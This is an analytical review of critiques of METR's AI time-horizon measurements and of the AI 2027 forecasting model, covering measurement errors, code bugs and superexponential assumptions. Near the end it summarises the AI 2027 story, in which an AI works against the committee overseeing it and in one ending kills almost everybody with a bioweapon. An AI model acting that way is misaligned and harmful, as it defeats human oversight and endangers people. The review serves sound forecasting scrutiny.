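On real issues from METR's codebase, the engineers who maintain the code were five to 18 times faster than METR's baseliners. This comparison, from METR's own appendix, gives the largest number in Witkin's critique. Witkin concludes that a task recorded as five hours long might take a suitably experienced engineer one hour, so an AI that completes it would look more capable than it is.

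Most of this gap reflects knowledge of the codebase. METR acknowledges on its page of current time horizons that its task lengths are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. It recommends interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Read this way, the numbers are not wrong, but anyone using them to predict when AI will replace experienced staff needs to adjust them. Many people who share the graph omit this qualification. Witkin is right that METR's own announcements also omitted it, since they described tasks by how long they take "humans".

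Some choices made the task lengths too short instead. METR left out failed attempts, often because the person had failed for an irrelevant reason. It also used the geometric mean of the successful times. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations that the ordinary average would have been about 25% higher.

Witkin correctly notes that the published ranges leave out uncertainty about the human times, and he expects that including it would make the ranges enormous. When ErnestScribbler later included it, the ranges widened by 14%. But that calculation covers only random error. If the whole pool of baseliners is slow, sampling more people from the same pool won't reveal it.

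### When errors in the lengths cancel out

Defenders of the graph often concede that its task lengths are too long but reply that the trend still holds. If every length is wrong by the same factor, the line shifts but keeps its slope, so the doubling time is still seven months. For example, if every task really takes a fifth as long as METR estimates, AI reaches any given ability about 16 months later than the graph suggests, because a factor of five is about 2.3 doublings at seven months each.

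Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. He argues that very short tasks take everyone about the same time, but a specialist may finish a long one in a fraction of the time a newcomer needs. The measured increase from one minute to eight hours is 480-fold, or 8.9 doublings, which takes 62 months at the measured rate. If the measured lengths were right at one minute but steadily more overstated for longer tasks, reaching fivefold at eight hours, the true increase would be only 96-fold, or 6.6 doublings. The true doubling time would then be about 9.5 months.

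Such an error could delay a forecast date by years. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of working time. An AI with a measured horizon of one hour is 52 months away from that if the task lengths are right, and 68 months away if they are all five times too long. With the growing error, it is 84 months away if the error keeps growing beyond eight hours, and 68 if it levels off there.

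The reply that errors cancel is therefore valid only for one kind of error, and the evidence about which kind METR has is mixed. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin rightly cites this as proof that the lengths are inflated, but it weakens his argument about the trend. Five minutes of overhead doubles the recorded length of a five-minute task but hardly changes that of an eight-hour task. Correcting for this widens the gap between short and long tasks, so the doubling time falls from seven months to just under six. ErnestScribbler names another possible bias, which nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks look shorter than they would for a typical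 baseliner, and the trend is again faster than it appears.

Kwa defends the long-run trend by pointing out that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. This is a good defence, because a fivefold error that builds up over that whole span would lengthen the doubling time only from seven months to about 8.5. ErnestScribbler also tested the doubling time and found it robust.

The defence is much weaker for recent progress. According to Kwa, his METR colleague Tom Cunningham objected that most of the longer tasks have only estimated lengths, with no baselines. If those estimates are systematically wrong, METR may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is a doubling every four months. If the task lengths are right at one hour but twice the true length at 16 hours, the true horizon has reached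 only eight hours and the doubling time is 5.3 months. A twofold error over this shorter range matters as much as a fivefold error did over the longer one.

METR calculated in its March note that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the truth. When measurements are this noisy, the most extreme ones tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR recorded. This matters mostly for forecasters who extend the faster recent trend rather than the seven-month trend, and the choice between the two makes a large difference to their dates.

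### Whether length measures difficulty

Marcus and Davis object to the graph's vertical axis, which measures tasks by how long they take people. That time depends on the question's length, the reasoning involved, the person's knowledge and much else, and they find it not credible that an AI's success rate tracks this mix of factors with any precision. They argue that someone could probably assemble one set of tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. METR's figure of four minutes for GPT-4 would then be arbitrary. They also ask where songwriting would go on such a graph, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

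Fithian and Nguyen's reanalysis supports the objection for GPT-4, whose horizon is below 30 minutes, a range in which a task's length hardly affects its difficulty. The recent models' horizons are above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, so the objection is much weaker for them.

Length remains a poor predictor of success on any particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI also found no correlation between price and a model's success on a set of freelance programming jobs, although a job's price ought to reflect the hours involved. Kwa admits in his note that he still can't explain this result.

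Marcus and Davis also warned that software might be unlike other kinds of work. METR tested this in July 2025 by applying its method to other domains, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for visual computer use were far shorter. Kwa adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. The two critics were therefore right that a horizon for software tasks tells us little about how long a task AI can manage in general. The July study counts against their stronger conclusion, that nobody can use such a graph to make predictions.

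Witkin makes a related complaint about realism. METR scored its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which describe how real work differs from a tidy test, and no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result. Leading with it would at least have discouraged people from assuming that a model with a one-hour horizon can do any one-hour job. But the 30% figure describes the models of early 2025, and we can't infer from one year's low success rate how fast the rate is rising.

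Late in 2025 another critic, writing on LessWrong, counted the tasks that determined the year's headline results. The best models' horizon had risen from about one hour to more than four, but only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but none of those of two to four hours. There were only about six of these longer tasks, and the critic believed that most were cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have had reasons not to train the model for. The failures lowered its fitted horizon to 59 minutes, and solving one or two more tasks could have raised it noticeably.

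The count was right, and anyone could confirm it because METR publishes the data. The same critic also suspected that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically, but that was wrong. A METR researcher replied that many other curves give the same trend. A curve can turn one more solved task into a longer horizon, but it doesn't determine when an AI company releases a model that solves that task.

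### What METR corrected

METR changed its published numbers in two main ways in early 2026. First, it released Time Horizon 1.1, a new suite of 228 tasks that added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. The HCAST portion grew from 97 tasks to 157. This partly answered the complaint about the 14 tasks. Kwa's note had already acknowledged that shortage and mentioned plans for an update. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. The new suite made progress look faster. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Critics were right that the evidence had been thin, but adding to it pointed to earlier dates.

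The second change, on 3 March 2026, corrected a clear mistake. METR's code for fitting the curves included regularization, a standard technique that penalises large parameter values to avoid fitting noise. The penalty applied to β, so it made every curve flatter than the data warranted. For a strong AI that solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the old values had been up to 25% too high. If horizons double every four months, they grow by 25% in a little under six weeks.

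METR does not say who found the mistake in either its note or its log of updates. The code was public, so outsiders could have found it, but there is no basis for crediting them.

The note also describes several weaknesses larger than the mistake itself. The fitted curve gives a strong AI almost no chance of failing very easy tasks, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved its record. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the task lengths might change the longest horizons by another 30%, though the effect could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Nearly all these adjustments leave the horizons inside METR's published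 ranges.

METR also tested Witkin's charge of contamination. He had found that a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which AI companies may have included in their training data. When METR removed the tasks it considered public, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizons of most models moved by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of five AI research tasks on which it had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The test may not settle the question, because METR counted far fewer public tasks than Witkin did.

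Much of Witkin's case uses facts that METR had already published, including the maintainers' speed, the unrealistic tasks and the public solutions. METR had also reported the pay scheme and the recruitment through its staff's contacts, but did not treat them as limitations. Witkin was right to do so. His argument that errors may grow with task length was more useful, because the usual defence of the trend fails if they do. He overreaches when he concludes that the graph contains no usable signal. None of his criticisms is known to have changed a published number.

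Fithian and Nguyen made the most constructive outside contribution. METR had found that its curves predicted unseen results better when all the AIs shared one value of β. The two statisticians confirmed this, then improved the predictions further by letting task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take. Their version changes what particular horizons mean, especially those below 30 minutes, but they do not dispute the exponential growth.

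### Measurements beyond the end of the task suite

By the time METR had fixed its curves, it was running out of hard tasks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the bio anchors report, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and METR had guessed the lengths of many of the long tasks.

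In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) still judged the model roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. It also saw the model misread subtle instructions and prioritise poorly in open-ended research.

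In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's replacement for the exhausted suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the best models will go from a 40-hour horizon to a 167-hour one in seven or eight months. METR's original extrapolation put the 167-hour horizon in 2030. Critics had warned that its lengths were inflated and its trend too steep, but so far progress has been faster than the trend predicted.

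The new suite doesn't remove the doubt about long tasks. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and these estimates could contain the systematic error that Cunningham described. METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

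A day later, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the gap between tests and real work undermines the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He cites an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. He reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real internal work and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

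The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into METR's units, not from a measurement by METR, whose suite could not reliably measure horizons that long at the time. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures on short tasks, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. The ratios are therefore uncertain, but a large gap is not surprising, because METR's own horizons differ by up to a hundredfold between domains.

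Naam's claim about growth is more damaging. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A constant gap between tests and real work would only push back a forecast's dates, as a uniform error in task lengths does, but a widening gap would mean the tests overstate how fast AI is improving at the work forecasters care about most. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but unlike most complaints about the graph, this one concerns something AI companies can keep measuring.

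## The extrapolation model behind AI 2027

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's best programmers. Critics found a programming error and several poorly supported assumptions in the model. Correcting them nearly doubled the predicted time until a superhuman coder in one version of the forecast. The critics and the forecasters still disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, which strongly affects the forecast.

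### Two methods and a research speedup

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) say an AI company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, used two methods to estimate when this would happen, and each entered his own numbers.

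The time-horizon-extension method starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. METR's doubling time was seven months over the long run but three and a half since 2024, and Jurkovic and Lifland used a median of four and a half. They then had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about a month and a half of working time. Lifland chose ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed are slower than a company's own staff. His range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

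Growing from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes about 16.3 doublings, which is 73 months at four and a half months each. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten doublings, or 45 months. The method then adds roughly four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than the ones they have released.

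Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. The forecasters first estimated when an AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. They then estimated how long AI would need to handle tidy software projects that take people about a month, and guessed how long it would take to overcome the remaining obstacles. Lifland allowed 3 months for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 1.4 for juggling several projects, 1.7 for a company's specialised work, 6.9 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked.

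Those guesses add up to about 25 months. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, invited to fill in the same list, gave about 62 months. Their median for the superhuman coder was 2032, while Lifland's was December 2028. Much of this method's output therefore came directly from personal judgement about abilities that no AI yet had.

Both methods measure the remaining distance in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation covers that distance faster and faster as AI takes over more of the research. In Lifland's median estimate, AI made research on algorithms 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time superhuman coders existed. He and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms supplied half of all progress and that AI would not accelerate the other half, the growth of compute. A speedup of 8.5 in algorithms therefore makes overall progress 4.75 times as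 fast. Without the speedup from AI, Lifland's median in the benchmarks-and-gaps method came about four years later.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasters did not know whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and r is 0.9, then n doublings take

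T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T / (1 − r), which is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The first ten doublings take about 29 months, the next ten take about 10 months, and the infinitely many remaining doublings take about five and a half months in total. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite around January 2029, even if AI doesn't speed up research at all.

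titotal, a computational physicist, published this derivation in June 2025 after working through the model's roughly 300 lines of code. He also rearranged it to give the horizon after t months, which with these numbers is

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The formula divides by zero at 45 months and yields complex numbers for later dates, as titotal discovered when he tried to calculate the time horizon in 2030. The simulation never reaches those dates, because each run stops at the threshold for a superhuman coder. titotal accepted that a formula with this defect could still be a fair approximation over a shorter period. His stronger objection was that the 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10%, and not on how capable AI is at the start or how capable it has to become.

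The forecasters' own thresholds illustrate the problem. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference would separate their dates by 28 months if growth were exponential, but with superexponential growth it separates them by eight months.

Peter Johnson had raised the same problem that spring on a forum where he was so new that the site limited how often he could post. He reran the model with different starting horizons, including one of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter than the real one. An AI with that horizon could do nothing useful, yet the median moved only to 2035 and the most likely date barely changed. Lifland first defended the result, then agreed that it was unreasonable.

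Johnson also pointed out how much the superexponential runs influence the median. If they make up 45% of the total and all finish before the exponential runs, the median falls among the fastest ninth of the exponential runs. A commenter on titotal's article noticed that if the forecasters become less certain about exponential growth and widen its range, the median oddly moves earlier, because the fastest runs get faster.

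In December 2025 the authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker AI would improve much more slowly. In the nanosecond case, going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, each about 11% longer than the one after it. We calculate that the first doubling would take 16 years and that AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

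The reply is coherent, so the nanosecond example doesn't refute the curve itself. But the published code did not make the adjustment, so anyone who changed only the starting horizon got a meaningless answer. The reply also doesn't cover measurement errors, which are a much more realistic worry. If all of METR's tasks really take a fifth as long as it recorded, the true starting horizon is three minutes. The observed doubling time is still four and a half months, so there is no reason to lengthen it. The correction would then delay reaching Lifland's threshold by ten months with exponential growth, but by less than two with superexponential growth.

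titotal had also complained that the model treated the 15 minutes as exact, although METR published wide error bars. The authors answered that adding uncertainty would not change the result much. That is right for the superexponential runs, but only because their curve makes the starting point nearly irrelevant.

### The bug in the research speedup

The programming error was in the step that speeds up research. The simulation needed a rule for getting from a speedup of 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the end. If x is the fraction of the distance that AI has covered, the code used

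speedup = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

while Lifland had intended

speedup = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

Halfway through, the code's formula gives the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The intended formula, which applies exponential growth only to the part of the speedup above one, gives 1.87. Under that formula, going from a 10% speedup to 20% takes as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. Once the speedup is averaged with compute, the simulation's overall progress at the midpoint was 2.03 times the 2024 pace instead of 1.43 times, or about 40% too fast.

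A threefold speedup at some future date doesn't look obviously wrong, which may be why nobody noticed the problem. titotal exposed it by running the simulation backwards. The pace of research fell to about 0.6 in 2022, where 1 is the pace without any help from AI. This would mean that AI tools had slowed research by 40%, even though researchers could have ignored them. It also contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. The formula Lifland intended can't give a value below 1.

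titotal thought that the authors had simply chosen a bad equation. One commenter suggested keeping the human contribution fixed and letting only the AI contribution grow, which amounts to the intended formula. When Lifland first replied in June, he had not looked into this part closely and thought the speedup seemed reasonable. By December he had confirmed that the code did not do what he meant it to do. The original code supports his account, since it stores the speedups with one already subtracted, and this would be a strange choice for the formula it went on to use.

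Fixing the bug moved the time-horizon method's median forecast nine months later. It also weakened another of titotal's arguments. He had shown that the superexponential curve, when projected backwards, fit METR's measurements of older models badly, while the exponential curve fit them fairly well. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits those measurements much better, and the exponential curve misses the earliest ones.

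The forecasters admitted that this good fit was partly luck. They had not run a backcast before publishing, and said that doing so would have exposed the bug. The old measurements are also few and noisy, and METR used a different kind of task for the earliest ones, so they give the superexponential curve little support. But the poor backcast no longer counts against the curve.

### Smaller errors and a retraction

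titotal thought it was "crazy" that the 10% had no range at all, when the forecasters had given one to most of their other inputs. The date of any single run does depend heavily on it. To reach Lifland's threshold takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. Lifland had in fact added a range in May, shortly before titotal's article appeared, and the median moved by only one month. The criticism was correct, but slower and faster runs mostly offset each other.

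The criticism about RE-Bench was more embarrassing. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the best scores so far, which predicted that AI would match the best human score in 2026. But the simulation did not use this curve. It drew dates from ranges that the forecasters had typed in, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

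titotal at first wrote that the authors had left these ranges out of their write-up, and called this its clearest falsehood. He was wrong. The original text, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, lists them in a table just below the curve. titotal retracted the claim and apologised, but maintained that most readers would assume the curve had produced the result. That seems fair. The only reason the text gives for departing from the curve is that it was probably slightly too optimistic about the rate of progress. This would justify later dates, yet Jurkovic's range leaned earlier. The authors have since added a sentence to explain that their ranges only partly reflect the curve.

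The two sides also argued about where the logistic curve should level off. The forecasters had assumed a maximum score of about 2.0. When titotal instead estimated the maximum from the data, the curve levelled off at around 0.5, near the scores AI already had. Lifland replied that METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so a maximum of 0.5 is impossible. He was right, and titotal hadn't believed the result either. But data from the early part of a logistic curve can't show where it will level off, so the predicted date depended on the forecasters' guess.

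The authors agreed with one of titotal's objections and withdrew an argument, which had only been in a footnote. The forecast had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, and took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. But a shrinking delay means that true progress was slower than the release dates suggest. If a company releases two models a year apart, having held the first back for seven months and the second for one, it finished them 18 months apart.

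titotal's complaint about complexity is harder to judge. METR's graph had eleven data points. He counted about nine adjustable numbers in the time-horizon method and roughly five more in benchmarks-and-gaps. Normally this would be a warning of overfitting, since a curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through any set of points and still predict nothing. But the forecasters had not fitted their numbers to the eleven points. They had estimated each one separately, and they argued that if they left a factor out, they would only have to allow for it by intuition.

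That answers the charge of overfitting, but it also means METR's data provide little support for most of the numbers. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned some of them unintentionally towards his existing beliefs, and that having so many was a reason to distrust the forecast.

titotal then showed how little the eleven points could decide even about the shape of the curve. He fitted a superexponential curve to them, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later one about 8% shorter. He also fitted a curve of his own in which the growth rate rises at a steady pace. Both have three adjustable numbers, and they match the data about equally well. By 2030 the superexponential curve has reached infinity, while titotal's curve gives a horizon of a few months. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog, though Lifland found titotal's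 alternative curve less plausible. If the data can't tell the two apart, the choice has to rest on arguments about how AI acquires skills.

### How far the corrections moved the forecast

Johnson's criticism had a larger effect on the model than titotal's. Lifland revised both methods in May 2025, a month before titotal's article, and credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change, while noting that Johnson doesn't necessarily endorse them. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each on Lifland's median:

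| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from algorithms | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Share of progress from algorithms raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
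| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of compute growth | No change | 2 months later |
| Range for the 10% | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The separate effects don't add up exactly, because each comes from its own set of random runs.

The biggest change concerned diminishing returns. Johnson had complained that the model's AI researchers never ran short of anything, including the chips they needed for experiments. In the April version, making research five times as fast made progress on algorithms five times as fast. In the May version, AI still speeds up research, but the model combines labour and compute into a single measure of research effort and assumes that each doubling of the accumulated effort brings the same amount of progress. If the first 100 units of effort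 produce one advance, the next takes another 100 and the one after that takes 200.

These changes moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the bug that titotal's backcast exposed moved it again, to November 2029. Apart from a few small improvements the authors made themselves, about two thirds of the delay is due to Johnson and one third to titotal. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

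The forecasters called this a substantial change but a normal one for such a young field. It was clearly substantial, since the model's median was 28 months away in April 2025 and 55 months away after the corrections. But 30% is far from negligible, so the corrected model still supported the claim that 2027 was a plausible year. The new median was also very close to Lifland's overall forecast of 2030.

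titotal would not accept the corrected figure as a good forecast either. He wanted models to have either a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching past data, and thought this one had neither. The authors replied that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Their point is reasonable, but a model helps only if its assumptions are easy to see. Johnson thought the authors should have put the superexponential assumption first in their presentation, since it did so much to determine the result. Lifland agreed that they should have given it more prominence.

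### Whether each doubling gets easier

The corrections did not settle the case for superexponential growth. titotal thought 40 to 45% was far too much weight to give it. By December 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters had concluded that they should have given it more.

Their main argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon, because it would outperform people at tasks of every length. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI reaches that level with a finite amount of effective compute, its time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

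In April the authors had mentioned this argument but doubted it, because the measure requires an AI to succeed at least 80% of the time, not to beat people, and even a superhuman AI might fail more often as tasks get longer. Lifland later answered with a thought experiment about a human programmer who works 100 times faster than normal. This programmer could attempt a task 100 times in the time it usually takes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise a success. Both assumptions are questionable for a ten-year project with no clear test at the end.

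Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the curve must eventually bend upwards. The time horizon could grow exponentially until it reached centuries and only then accelerate, which would not change a forecast for the next few years. The authors accept that this is conceivable but think a gradual bend is more likely.

They argue that the bend might begin sooner because someone who can manage a one-year project already knows how to plan, divide up the work and notice mistakes, and a two-year project mostly needs more of the same. Short tasks, they say, depend more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge. titotal thought the opposite was more likely for language models, which learn from examples. There are countless tutorials for week-long jobs, but a year-long job usually calls for somebody with years of experience.

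titotal also asked what would cause the later doublings. With the April numbers, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. In that time a company could hardly gather new data or train a new model, and the simulation accounts for the help of AI researchers separately. This is a good objection to the far end of the curve. It matters less for the forecast itself, because most runs stop well before the horizon reaches 1,000 years.

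Lifland acknowledges that the model's most influential curve doesn't fit his own intuitions very well. He estimated how hard each doubling would be without first checking how his answers would affect the forecast. They implied that the curve bends too much at short horizons compared with long ones. From his experience of programming, he expected the effect to become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, but the 10% rule applies it from the first 15 minutes. He tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and fitted better, so he kept his original one.

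Johnson also objected that the forecast counted the same evidence twice. It cited the recent acceleration in METR's data in support of superexponential growth, but AI's help with research might explain that acceleration on its own. But in the model, a 1.1-fold speedup in algorithms makes overall progress only 5% faster, which can't account for a doubling time that fell from seven months to three and a half. The forecasters in any case agreed with titotal that the acceleration was weak evidence, since it might equally be a temporary jump or the start of a faster exponential trend.

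Measurements since then have not settled the matter. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month, so by December 2026 it should have dropped from 4.5 months to 2.5, or less with help from AI researchers. Recent estimates put it at about 3.6 months. That is shorter than AI 2027 assumed at the start, but it looks more like a steeper exponential trend than a continuing acceleration. But these estimates average over many models, so they could hide a recent change.

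### What the December 2025 model kept and changed

At the end of 2025 the authors and their colleagues replaced both methods with a single model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It still starts with METR's trend and a guess about the horizon needed to fully automate coding. It also keeps the superexponential formula, with each doubling about 8% easier than the last in Lifland's median estimate. The authors acknowledge that many of its other inputs are still intuitive guesses.

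They dropped RE-Bench and the logistic curve that had never affected the simulation. They replaced the separate list of obstacles with a single optional gap, and the superhuman coder with a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", an AI that could take over all of a company's coding work.

The new model measures progress in effective compute, so a slowdown in chips or investment now delays the growth of the time horizon. It also represents research in more detail, with AI first automating coding, then gradually acquiring "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them, and finally automating all AI research. Faster coding helps less and less because a company has limited compute for experiments. Users can change the inputs on a website and choose exponential growth, which addresses Johnson's complaint that the April presentation obscured that choice.

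With median inputs, the new model predicted full automation of coding in 2032, while the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the shift to better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and says the improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. Johnson's point about diminishing returns and titotal's backcast both concerned this part of the old model. The AI Futures Project says some of titotal's points helped it develop the new model, though the fixes from critics account for only part of the shift.

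The new model depends on superexponential growth no less than the old one did. One forum user who switched it to exponential growth found that the automated coder didn't arrive until 2042. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". One is that reasonable people disagree about superexponential growth and get vastly different dates as a result. Another is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

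They now give most weight to "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that the excess, which is the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. The April 2025 code had left out that subtraction. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

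This method depends much less on the shape of the curve, but its starting point is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered evidence ranging from a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 to a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4. If the true figure in mid-2026 was 1.2, the excess over 1 would have to double about 6.6 times, and the automated coder would arrive a year later than he expected.

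## Scenarios and how they are presented

Far more people know the story in *AI 2027* than the timelines model behind it. Critics found real faults in how *AI 2027* presented its forecast, including a graph whose curve did not come from the model, and journalists misreported its predictions. Objections to the story vary much more in quality, and some of the best came from people who share the authors' worries.

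### What the story claims

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating coding in early 2027. China steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of OpenBrain's best AI, and the race between China and the United States intensifies. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has AI far better than people at every cognitive task. A committee of officials and executives sees signs that the AI is working against them and votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee decides to continue, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everybody with a bioweapon. In the other, the company takes a few extra months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work.

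The authors thought the first ending was more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote the second partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were. On the main points, such as the date and whether the AI turns against its makers, they chose what seemed most likely. They then filled in many details that they expected to be wrong. For example, they gave the AI a specific set of goals that Lifland recalls rating at perhaps 10 or 20% likely.

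A story that contained only the most likely event of each month would have too few shocks. Lifland gives the example of a shock with a 3% chance of happening in any month. It is never the most likely event, but the chance of at least one such shock in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. He thinks the scenario probably includes too few. The possibility of such shocks is also one reason the authors' median forecasts were later than their most likely year. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, any of which would probably delay AI. None of these belongs in a most-likely story, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens.

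The authors chose 2027 for the story partly because it was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when they began drafting in early 2024. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's modelling persuaded him. The authors kept the original date because moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. They still considered 2027 about the most likely single year, but readers could easily take a year in the title for a deadline. Kokotajlo has since said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which he had also considered, would have been a better title.

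### How 2027 became a deadline

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Scott Alexander recommended it in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, partly because of Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published a forecast of the years up to 2026, which Alexander thought could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period so far.

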